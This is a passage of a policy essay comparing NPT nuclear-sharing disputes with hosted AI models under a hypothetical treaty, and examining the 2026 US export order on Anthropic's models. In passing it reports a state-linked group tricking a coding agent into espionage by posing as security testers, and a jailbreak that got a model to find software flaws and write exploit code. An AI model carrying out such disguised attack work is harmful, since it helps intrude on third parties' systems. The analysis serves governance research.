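The four-week conference in New York ended on 22 May. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, began with a "zero draft" of 91 operative paragraphs. A revised version contained a paragraph on nuclear sharing, and in mid-May the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* summed up the reaction in a heading, "Nuclear Sharing Is Not Faring Well". The paragraph was gone by the fourth draft. Sethi and Samudra (2026) find this unsurprising, because France had announced closer nuclear cooperation with eight European partners less than two months before the conference.

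The deletion is weak evidence for either side. Viet was cutting the text heavily in search of a consensus, and InDepthNews reports that he also removed an affirmation that the treaty's indefinite extension does not permit the indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That removal does not show that the parties had decided the extension permits indefinite possession. At most, deleting the nuclear-sharing paragraph suggests that the conference could not agree on any sentence about the subject.

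The conference adopted no final document. Viet announced on 22 May that the members could not agree even on the final eight pages, so he did not put them forward for adoption. Nuclear sharing was not the main reason. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

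It was the third failure in a row, and nuclear sharing had not caused the other two either. The United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the 2022 text over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. Governments that call nuclear sharing a clear violation have evidently not made a conference's success depend on it, which fits toleration better than acceptance. In late November a UN disarmament researcher still found the old divisions in place, as the title *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) indicates.

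### New partners and new arrangements

Meanwhile, nuclear cooperation in Europe was expanding. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 France announced its policy of "forward deterrence", under which it may temporarily send parts of its strategic air force to allied countries and invite allies to its nuclear exercises. MP-IDSA lists the partners as Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The French president alone would decide whether to use the weapons. The plan is closer to stationing than to NATO's full arrangement, in which an ally's own aircraft would carry the bomb.

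In their Nuclear Planning Group statement of 18 June, a month after the conference failed, the ministers also promised to keep "sharing the responsibilities, risks, and burdens" of collective defence by investing in the forces that NATO's nuclear mission requires. Xinhua's *Enhanced NATO nuclear sharing will lead to higher proliferation risks* (Guo, 2026) reports that the group announced it would boost NATO's "nuclear sharing capacity", but the ministers' phrase was "nuclear planning capacity".

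Guo is more reliable on Britain. His account of its plan to buy F-35A jets and join the mission matches what Kristensen and colleagues report. The plan makes a 1985 request from Sri Lanka relevant again. Sri Lanka asked the conference to confirm that Article I also banned transfers between nuclear states. The conference did not do so, though the article's wording already covers Britain as a recipient. If a British pilot took off with an American bomb, the United States would face the same legal question as with a Belgian pilot, but Britain would not, because Article II does not bind it.

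Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 banned the import, manufacture, possession and detonation of nuclear explosives, according to Kyiv Post's *Finland to Lift Ban on Nukes as Europe Talks Collective Deterrence*. In spring 2026 the government proposed lifting the ban. Arms Control Today reported that the ministry in charge wanted "to remove legal barriers" to Finland's defence as part of the alliance and to the full use of NATO's deterrence. Guo describes this as an intention to allow nuclear weapons to be stationed in Finland, which goes further than the ministry's statement. He also writes that the Finnish parliament passed the change in June, which needs confirmation from a Finnish source.

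The planning group's senior advisory body met in Helsinki on 21 October, as NATO (2026) announced, so Finland is clearly taking part in nuclear planning. But repealing a national ban does not change Finland's duties under Article II. American bombs or nuclear-trained pilots in Finland would raise the same questions as in Belgium.

The expansion weakens one of NATO's arguments. The nuclear powers at Geneva knew about American bombs in West Germany and wrote the treaty to accommodate them, but NATO can't make that argument for a Polish or Finnish role, just as Russia can't for Belarus. A new arrangement has to rely on the claim that nothing is transferred to the ally while the nuclear state keeps control.

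### Acceptance, toleration or dispute?

The treaty's members have not accepted the US reading in the sense that treaty law requires. They came closest in 1975, when they declared that all parties had observed Articles I and II. Governments have clearly objected since 1980, and the objectors now include the Non-Aligned Movement, which contains more than half of the treaty's members. Guo counts more than 120 countries that have submitted papers against nuclear sharing or extended deterrence. Some of those papers criticize the policy without alleging a breach, so not all of these governments necessarily consider the practice illegal.

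"Tolerated" describes the members' response to the US reading better than "accepted". They have kept the treaty, extended it and continued negotiating with the states they accuse. Some parts of the reading have also been disputed more than others. Stationing has had the most support, from Venezuela as well as from both military blocs, and some of its opponents asked for a new ban as if none existed. Joint planning has attracted less attention at the conferences than bombs on foreign soil. There is no sign that anyone outside NATO has accepted the claim that the treaty lapses in war, and the 1985 phrase "under any circumstances" counts somewhat against that claim.

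Hood concludes that later practice has not changed the 1968 meaning of Articles I and II, except on war. This seems right. If fifty years of American practice could not establish an agreement that nuclear sharing is lawful, then twenty years of complaints from critics could not establish an agreement that it is unlawful. Those who find the drafting record persuasive on stationing can still rely on it.

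To end the stalemate, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2023) proposed that if the states concerned did not stop nuclear sharing, the treaty's members should decide "by vote at the next review conference" that the treaty does not permit it. The critics might well win such a vote, which would show how few governments share the American reading. The vote would not bind the states that opposed it, however, because a majority vote is not an agreement among all the parties.

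## Would the treaty's wording cover a foreign state's use of a hosted model?

The NPT's members have disagreed for decades about how Articles I and II apply to nuclear bombs stationed in allied countries. An AI treaty could easily lead to the same disagreement, for example if governments worried about the most dangerous AI models copied the two articles and replaced "nuclear weapon" with "model".

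The new Article I would forbid a provider state to transfer models, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", or to help a user state in any way to make or acquire them. The new Article II would forbid user states to receive these transfers or to seek or receive help in making models. Assume that the treaty lists the models it covers and that "model" means the weights, the only part of a hosted model that anyone could hand over. If "model" also covered the running service, renting out that service would be a transfer on any reading.

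Nobody seems to have published a comparison of nuclear sharing and hosted AI models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those works deal with secrecy, arms races, inspections and liability, but the review does not mention nuclear sharing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty modelled on the NPT that would restrict exports of advanced chips, but a ministry that sends text to a server abroad imports no chips. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from the nuclear record, with no court ruling, government statement or published study to support them.

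### Five arrangements

The positions in the Geneva negotiations suggest three readings of the copied clause. The permissive reading follows the British test of 1966, under which a state proliferates only if it lets another state use the weapon without the first state's "explicit and concurrent decision". The Soviet reading, based on Moscow's 1965 draft, also rules out letting other states take part in ownership, control or use. The non-aligned reading rules out moving weapons to other countries at all, as well as giving those countries a say in nuclear policy.

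The final NPT text left out the proposed Soviet ban on participation and Mexico's proposed ban on stationing, so the table's permissive column is probably closest to what the copied words would mean. The other columns show the objections that governments wanting a stricter treaty would raise.

| Arrangement | Permissive reading | Soviet reading | Non-aligned reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry uses a public API | Allowed: the provider runs each request and can refuse it | Forbidden: the ministry takes part in the model's use | Unclear: nothing enters the user state, but the ministry uses the model from there |
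| The provider runs a dedicated government service on its own servers | Allowed, if the provider can still refuse requests | Forbidden: the user state uses the model and may help control it | Forbidden: the user state gets a privilege and a say in policy |
| The provider keeps weights in a data centre it runs on the user state's soil | Allowed, like stationing | Storage allowed, but local use forbidden | Forbidden: the weights are on the user state's territory |
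| The user state holds the operating keys to that data centre | Forbidden if it can run the model alone; allowed if the provider must also act | Forbidden: the user state has a share of control | Forbidden, for the same reason as above and because of the keys |
| The provider state promises to hand over weights in a crisis | Promise allowed; handover forbidden, unless the treaty lapses in a crisis | Forbidden from the start: the promise grants a right to future control and use | Forbidden: the promise plans for a transfer |

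The Soviet draft is harsher on the public API than the non-aligned states would be, even though it tolerated stationing, which they opposed. This is because a ministry that sends a model a thousand requests a day is plainly taking part in its use. By June 1966 Moscow was applying a narrower test, whether an ally could use the weapon over American objections, and the API would pass it.

The non-aligned states would have less reason to complain. An API open to any customer gives allies no "special dispensation" of the kind India objected to, and the ministry has no say in the provider's policy. However, the Latin American proposal, as Hood quotes it, would also have obliged each state to prevent the "use" of nuclear weapons in its territory. It is unclear whether an official in Berlin who sends a request to a model hosted in Virginia is using that model in Germany.

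With a dedicated service, the provider might run a separate copy of the model for one government, relax some filters for police or military work, and meet officials regularly to discuss what the model should do. The meetings resemble those of the Nuclear Planning Group, and they give officials a say in the settings, which is less than the power to run the model. The relaxed filters matter more, because the provider gives up in advance some of the refusals that the permissive reading relies on. If the provider also trains its copy on the ministry's documents, it creates a new set of weights, which the ministry might partly own under the contract. The Soviet draft would forbid this shared ownership, but the British test would not, since it allowed allies to own shares in a missile fleet.

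A data centre run by the provider is the closest match to Kleine Brogel. In 2025 OpenAI began offering to build and operate data centres abroad that would serve localised versions of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). The company would work with the US government to decide where its technology could go. Anyone who defends stationing would have to accept this arrangement, but Mexico's proposed ban, which covered installation "by anyone on their behalf", would prohibit it.

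Custody would be weaker than at a nuclear base, though. American soldiers guard the bombs in Belgium, and the Belgian police could not remove one without confronting them. A company's security guards are unlikely to resist the local police, so the provider would have to rely on encryption to keep the weights secret after a seizure.

If a user state holds operating keys but the provider must also act before the model runs, the keys give the state a veto, like the second key in a dual-key system. If the keys alone let the state run the model without the provider's consent, that is proliferation even under the British test.

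An "air-gapped" system, which is cut off from outside networks, comes close to the second case. The provider cannot log, refuse or stop requests that never reach it, much as the United States cannot relock a bomb after an allied pilot has taken off. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency bought an air-gapped cloud for its analysis and training centre (Google Cloud, 2025; Computer Weekly, *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*). Google Cloud has separately offered its Gemini models for customers' own machines, including air-gapped ones. Whether the buyer controls such a model would depend on who administers it and whether it stops working without regular renewals from Google. An alliance's agency would count as a recipient under the copied clause, just as a state would.

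The buyer of an air-gapped system might be able to run the model but not read its weights. The seller would then have transferred control without transferring the weapon, a case Hood thinks the NPT's separate ban on transferring control may have been meant to cover. Practical examples are hard to find with bombs but could become common with models.

A promise to hand over a model's weights in a crisis resembles the American plan to release bombs to allies in a war. Under the American argument of 1967, the promise would be allowed because it transfers nothing "unless and until" somebody acts on it. Training the user state's engineers for the handover, or installing the chips they would need, raises the same problem under the treaty's ban on assistance as training allied pilots does. The handover would be a transfer on any reading of the treaty, so the provider state would have to argue that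 the treaty stops binding it in a crisis.

That argument would be even weaker than it is for nuclear weapons. Fisher said that the NPT's purpose has failed once general war has begun, but a cyberattack or a trade dispute would not defeat the purpose of an AI treaty. The results would also last longer, because a government that receives weights can keep using and copying them after the crisis ends, whereas an allied pilot who receives a bomb can only use it once or bring it back.

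### Use without transfer

The NPT bans transfer, and a foreign state can use a hosted model without any transfer. The weights stay on the provider's servers while foreign governments, firms and residents use the model every day. Under nuclear sharing, by contrast, the United States has kept bombs in Europe since 1954 and has never used one there in war, and the power to use them has stayed in Washington.

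Under the permissive reading, an ally can provide a base for bombs and train pilots, but it cannot launch a nuclear attack on its own. The same reading lets a state that uses a hosted model translate documents, write software and search its networks for flaws, which is most of what it wanted the model for, though it has no assurance that the service will continue and is not free to alter or inspect the model. If the drafters of an AI treaty feared what a state could do with a model, a ban on transferring weights would not address much of that concern.

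Outside nuclear sharing, the NPT contains one precedent for use without transfer. In the 1960s some governments hoped to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. Article I forbids the transfer of explosive devices for any purpose, but Article V promises non-nuclear states the "potential benefits" of peaceful explosions at the lowest possible charge. The obvious way to keep both commitments was for a nuclear state to set off the device itself, as a service to the other country. The nuclear states never provided this service, but the treaty's drafters evidently thought that one state could sell another the effects of a device without transferring the device itself.

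*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares access to frontier models with access to the American Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis afterwards. People all over the world use GPS receivers while the satellites stay under American control, and nobody regards receiving the signal as receiving a satellite. GPS is a better comparison than nuclear sharing for the public API and the dedicated service. The sharing precedent becomes useful only when the provider transfers weights or keys, or promises to.

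Woodward and Rogoyski describe a wider shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". Cold War export controls restricted machines and blueprints, while the US order of June 2026 restricted access to a running service. Like the Cold War controls, the copied clause controls things rather than relationships.

### Does the provider decide on each use?

Under the British test, a nuclear state must make an explicit and concurrent decision, meaning one that accompanies the use. For a bomb, this would be the president's order. The provider of a hosted model opens an account and issues a key, and the model then answers perhaps millions of requests, few of which any employee reads.

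A standing permission would not have met the test in 1966. If President Johnson had told the West German government that it could fire American missiles unless he objected, the negotiators in Geneva would not have called that a concurrent decision, even though he could have withdrawn the permission later.

Hosted use differs in an important way because the provider's own server carries out every request. This is more like an ally asking for an American air strike than like an ally flying the mission, and a request for a strike has never counted as a transfer. The provider can also screen each request automatically and refuse it. If a filter blocks a request for help with malware, the provider has in effect decided about that use through a rule it set earlier.

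However, a filter can only enforce rules about what it recognises. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group tricked the model into treating the work as defensive security testing and left an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Anthropic's servers carried out each step, so Anthropic had control in the sense that it could have stopped the operation at any time. But it did not decide to let a foreign state attack anyone, because it did not know this was happening.

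A standing permission with screening therefore satisfies the British test only for uses the provider can identify. The provider can interrupt other uses, which is valuable but weaker than deciding whether to allow them. With an air-gapped model, the provider has neither power unless the permission expires and the provider has to renew it.

The test also requires a state to make the decision. A company's filter does not carry out a state's decision unless the state has told the company what to block. The US government's intervention in June 2026 showed that it could order a provider to withhold a model from foreigners, but this general power to forbid use does not make the company's approval of a particular request an act of the government.

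### Can an answer be forbidden assistance?

The copied clause would ban more than transfers. The NPT bars a nuclear state from assisting a non-nuclear state "in any way" to make or acquire a weapon. The copied clause would likewise bar a provider state from helping a user state build its own model. A hosted model could give that help without its weights leaving the server. For example, a government laboratory might ask it to write training software, find errors in a chip cluster or produce text for training another model.

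The user state could also break the copied clause. Article II forbids it to "seek or receive any assistance in the manufacture" of whatever the treaty bans, so its officials could violate the clause by asking for such help, even if the model refused.

Distillation, or training one model to imitate another, is the clearest case. The user state trains a model on the provider's outputs and ends up with weights of its own. The state could plausibly argue that it had bought text and received no transfer, but it would find it much harder to deny that it had received assistance in manufacture.

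Ordinary help with programming is a harder case. Much of the code that a model writes for a tax office would also be useful to an AI laboratory, so a literal reading of "in any way" would cover a large share of what a hosted model does. The NPT's members do not read the phrase so broadly. They sell one another reactors and train one another's physicists, which Article IV encourages for peaceful purposes, and inspectors check what happens to the nuclear material. An AI treaty that copied the wording would have neither a peaceful-use article nor inspectors to limit the ban. A court would presumably read in a requirement that the help be specific or knowing, but the copied text does not contain one.

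*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how states could prevent the spread of AI systems that can automate research banned by an AI treaty. It assumes that someone evading the ban would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so it concentrates on securing weights. That makes sense if providers monitor how their hosted models are used, but otherwise a user could do some of the same research through an API. The paper also suggests restricting the spread of algorithms and data, and cites a US rule that classifies information about nuclear weapon design as soon as it exists.

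The NPT may already cover some of a hosted model's answers. The treaty bans assistance as well as transfer, so it could apply if an American company's model gave a non-nuclear government substantial help with designing a warhead. Whether the United States had broken the treaty would depend on whether it was responsible for the company's model, and Article I does not mention private firms.

### Copies, thefts and imitations

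The word "transfer" suits objects that can be in only one place. If the United States gives away a bomb, it no longer has that bomb, but a company that sends out a copy of its weights keeps the original, and the recipient can make more copies. A clause about models would have to forbid copying explicitly, or a provider state might claim that it had transferred nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published weights to encryption software, which also spreads as files, and contrasts them with the centrifuges used to enrich uranium.

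Theft is a more serious problem for the same reason. Stealing a bomb leaves an empty vault, and the bomb's lock may stop the thief from using it, whereas a company may not notice that someone has copied its weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) explains that the weights embody the computing power, data and research that went into a model, so in some cases a thief could make full use of the model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Defending against a leading state's intelligence service would require the highest level. Security may have improved since, but a treaty would still rely on private companies to protect weights that states want to steal.

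A state that stole a model's weights would break the copied Article II, because it would "otherwise acquire" a model. The victim would probably not be in breach, because it did not transfer the weights. The NPT has the same gap, but military guards make it tolerable for nuclear weapons.

A user may be able to deduce a hosted model's weights by collecting enough prompts and answers, without stealing anything. *SpliTEE* (2026), which proposes a way to keep users' data private from a model's provider, also aims to stop users from inferring the provider's weights. It treats this as easy when the provider hosts the model, but it leaves out attacks that rely on collecting prompts and answers. That is reasonable for a system designer, but a treaty negotiator would have to consider these attacks, because every answer the provider sells gives a foreign laboratory a little more material to learn from.

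### Locks for models

A permissive action link lets the United States keep a bomb in Belgium that Belgians could not arm if they seized it. A similar lock for AI would make the weights useless to anyone without the provider's consent, which would strengthen the argument that the treaty permits the data centre abroad and the storage of weights there before a crisis. Hatz reports that Jeffrey Ding considered "Permissive Action Links for AI" in a study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology. Ding found that sharing complex security devices requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

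The most advanced protection on the market is confidential computing, in which processors keep data encrypted while they work on it. Normally, anyone who controls a server or can physically reach it can read the model's weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Intel and NVIDIA hardware that encrypts weights in memory and on the connections between chips, so that the operator can run a model without being able to read or alter it. In the paper's tests, after some tuning, a protected model ran almost as fast as an unprotected one. NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini would run under this protection on customers' own premises (Hecht, *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*).

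Researchers disagree about whether confidential computing protects a model's weights in a chip's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says that it protects data in motion but does not stop an attacker from reconstructing the model from the weights in memory, and proposes scattering and rearranging them there. The benchmark paper says that the weights stay encrypted in memory too. The disagreement matters for a data centre abroad, where the attacker could be a government with unlimited time and physical access to the machines.

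Confidential computing stops the operator from reading the weights but not from running them, so even perfect secrecy would not amount to a permissive action link. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that such systems secure the environment but do not protect the model file once it leaves that environment.

Other researchers try to build the lock into the model. *LLA* (2025) describes a method that adds steps to a finished model to shuffle its intermediate results according to a secret key. The method then adjusts the weights so that the model works properly only on chips modified to hold the right key. The provider could send the locked file over a public channel, and a wrong key would badly degrade the results. The purpose is close to that of the bomb's lock, but a model that works badly is less safe than a bomb that will not arm.

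According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, organisations frequently want to adapt their models to new tasks, but the further training often undoes such a lock and restores full access. The paper's solution is to update only part of the network, so that the lock in the rest survives. A survey of image-generating models, *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), finds that such locks are much less developed than methods for proving who owns a model after someone has taken it. Proof of ownership would help a company in court but would not stop a government from using the model.

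The lock could also be built into the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of tiny security circuits in each AI chip. Each circuit would produce a random number and wait for a licence that an outside authority had signed for that number. A valid licence would add to the circuit's allowance, and each operation would use some of it. When the allowance reached zero, the circuit would stop doing its part of the chip's work. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of a leading NVIDIA chip.

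Chip licences that expire would give the provider state a form of control it does not have over nuclear weapons, since a permissive action link does not lock itself again after take-off. Nobody would need to send the chip an "off" signal, and licences could travel by satellite link or on a storage device, so the design might work in an air-gapped data centre. However, each renewal would cover days of use rather than a single request. Under the British test, renewing a licence would be a concurrent decision about the period, but not about what the user did during it.

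Petrie is mainly concerned with a well-funded private group that wants to unlock chips in secret. He treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious threat, which a provider would face if relations with the user state broke down. He also expects that new chips will take years to design and longer to replace the old ones, and that operators of sealed data centres may object to sending any data out. He suggests later work on licences that apply only to particular weights or that need the consent of several parties.

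*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a stricter system in which chips would encrypt weights during training and an international body could hold the keys. This resembles the crisis promise, with locked weights already in place and a key that arrives later. The paper acknowledges that the system would not prevent misuse by the developer itself. An earlier study of such hardware controls, *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), listed encrypted weights and expiring licences among its options. It was confident that some version was feasible but said several technical problems remained unsolved.

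Confidential computing is commercially available, locks inside models exist in research papers, and the self-expiring chip is still a design. There is no public sign that any company has deployed a frontier model with the equivalent of a permissive action link. Until one does, the best way to keep control of a hosted model is to keep its weights in the supplier's own country.

### Criticism of the nuclear analogy

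Critics of nuclear comparisons usually address broader ideas than the sharing precedent, such as proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but some of their objections also apply here. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary, gives three: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, and its strategic value rises by degrees.

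The most damaging objection to the copied clause is that hosted models have general uses. Governments could agree to ban transfers of nuclear weapons partly because hospitals and schools don't need them. Axios reports that the localised versions of ChatGPT would focus on health care and education. If the clause counted these services as transfers, patients and pupils would lose something useful to prevent a military use. If it allowed them, it would be hard to stop a ministry from using the same account for military planning. The treaty would need to distinguish between uses, which Articles I and II do not do.

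Private ownership adds to the problem. The NPT bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", including private bodies, but the ban binds only states. That was sensible when governments owned all the bombs, but companies own the leading AI models, and international law does not generally make a state responsible for what a private firm does on its own account. If a company published its model's weights, anyone could obtain them, and the provider state could say it had transferred nothing. A clause copied from the NPT would therefore not cover publication, the most complete form of transfer, unless states also promised to control their companies.

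Scholars disagree more about scarcity. Belfield argues that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the nuclear one. He writes that the goods nuclear suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that such an advantage is temporary, that smugglers have taken many advanced chips to China, and that better algorithms reduce the need for them. Both arguments concern who can build a model. Access to a hosted model is much easier to withhold, since the provider can cancel a key, so the scarcity objection is weakest for the public API and strongest once the weights have left the provider's premises.

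Hatz defends nuclear comparisons on different grounds. She accepts most of the differences that critics list but finds that the works she reviewed seldom depend on close similarity. They use nuclear history to borrow vocabulary, to warn about what is unlikely to work, and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. One proposes an "NPT+", which would combine limited spread of advanced AI with rules on its use. Her defence suits the sharing precedent fairly well, because the precedent offers a detailed distinction between possession, custody and control, and a warning about treaties that leave "control" undefined. But it does not follow that the conclusion about US bombs in Belgium should also decide a case about German ministries using a hosted model.

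The NPT's ban on transferring nuclear weapons need never expire, because an old bomb is still a bomb. A model's value is a matter of degree and falls as its capabilities become easier to obtain, so an AI treaty would have to keep revising its list of covered models, or it would soon forbid the transfer of things that anyone could download. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that matching a 2023 model trained for tens of millions of dollars would cost less than ten million in 2026. They also describe a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, by British and American government testers. Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in about twenty on average. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest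 closed models. A user state cut off from the best models could fall back on a weaker one that can still do some of the same work.

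## Did the United States treat remote use of a model as an export in 2026?

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government treated foreigners' remote use of two hosted models as an export. It did so in letters to one company, Anthropic, and published no legal explanation. Several export lawyers doubt that US law allowed it. The government withdrew the requirement before any court had tested it. In November it issued a rule on remote access to chips, which does not cover hosted models.

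### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so anyone who got around Fable 5's safeguards might gain some of the same ability.

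Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a partial way around them, known as a jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent its order when that failed (*Scoop*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

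The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. US regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a German living in California could have kept using the models with a green card but not with a temporary visa.

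Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model used by "hundreds of millions of people". It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

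Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

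On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers at Spencer Fane, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

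Foreign partners did not get Mythos 5 back immediately. On the day the order ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to them. Washington evidently had a say over foreign use even when no licence was necessary. Anthropic had also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). That could let it apply a future order to foreigners without affecting American customers, which would remove one source of pressure on the government to back down.

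### What US law calls an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, an export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export.

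The rules also cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a machine's design. Technology can reach a foreigner without leaving the country. If a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa, it has "released" technology to him, and the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export".

For a release to occur, the technology has to become known to the foreign person. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, quotes a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. "Potential access" is not a release either, because it reveals nothing.

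For a hosted model, this leaves open whether anything controlled leaves the United States when an official in Berlin sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, and whether the provider releases any technology to a German engineer who sends the same prompt from San Francisco. The weights stay on the server in both cases.

BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items for companies to check. An is-informed letter instead imposes a licence requirement on one company, immediately and in private. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

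Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22 of the regulations applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

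Neither power fits the order easily. The second is about particular countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. Under the first, section 4817 requires an interagency and public notice process before officials identify an emerging technology. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed it. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), contains twelve questions, including whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

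### Commerce's earlier position

Before June 2026, BIS held that letting foreigners use software over a network was not an export, provided they received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown traces this position to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry relied on widely and which were still on the agency's website during the dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the regulations do not apply to renting out computing power because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

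Congress seems to have understood the law in the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which suggests that it doubted its existing power, although agencies sometimes ask for a law merely to remove doubt about a power they think they have. The bill had not become law as of November.

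The opinions leave some room for argument, because someone who rents a computer gets back the result of work they supplied, while Fable 5's answer might contain something the user did not know, such as working code for breaking into a bank. Export law has long covered sending technical secrets abroad by email, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether a person or a model wrote the message. This reasoning would justify controlling certain answers, but it would not make every use of a model an export.

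### The government's defence

The Commerce Department did not answer Reuters' questions about its legal authority, so its case has to be drawn from Lutnick's letters and officials' remarks. In the first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and called the order a last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

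These are reasons to worry about the models, but they do not explain why using one is an export. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the government's best legal case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). The argument is that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". That would justify acting quickly, but it assumes there was a deemed export to stop.

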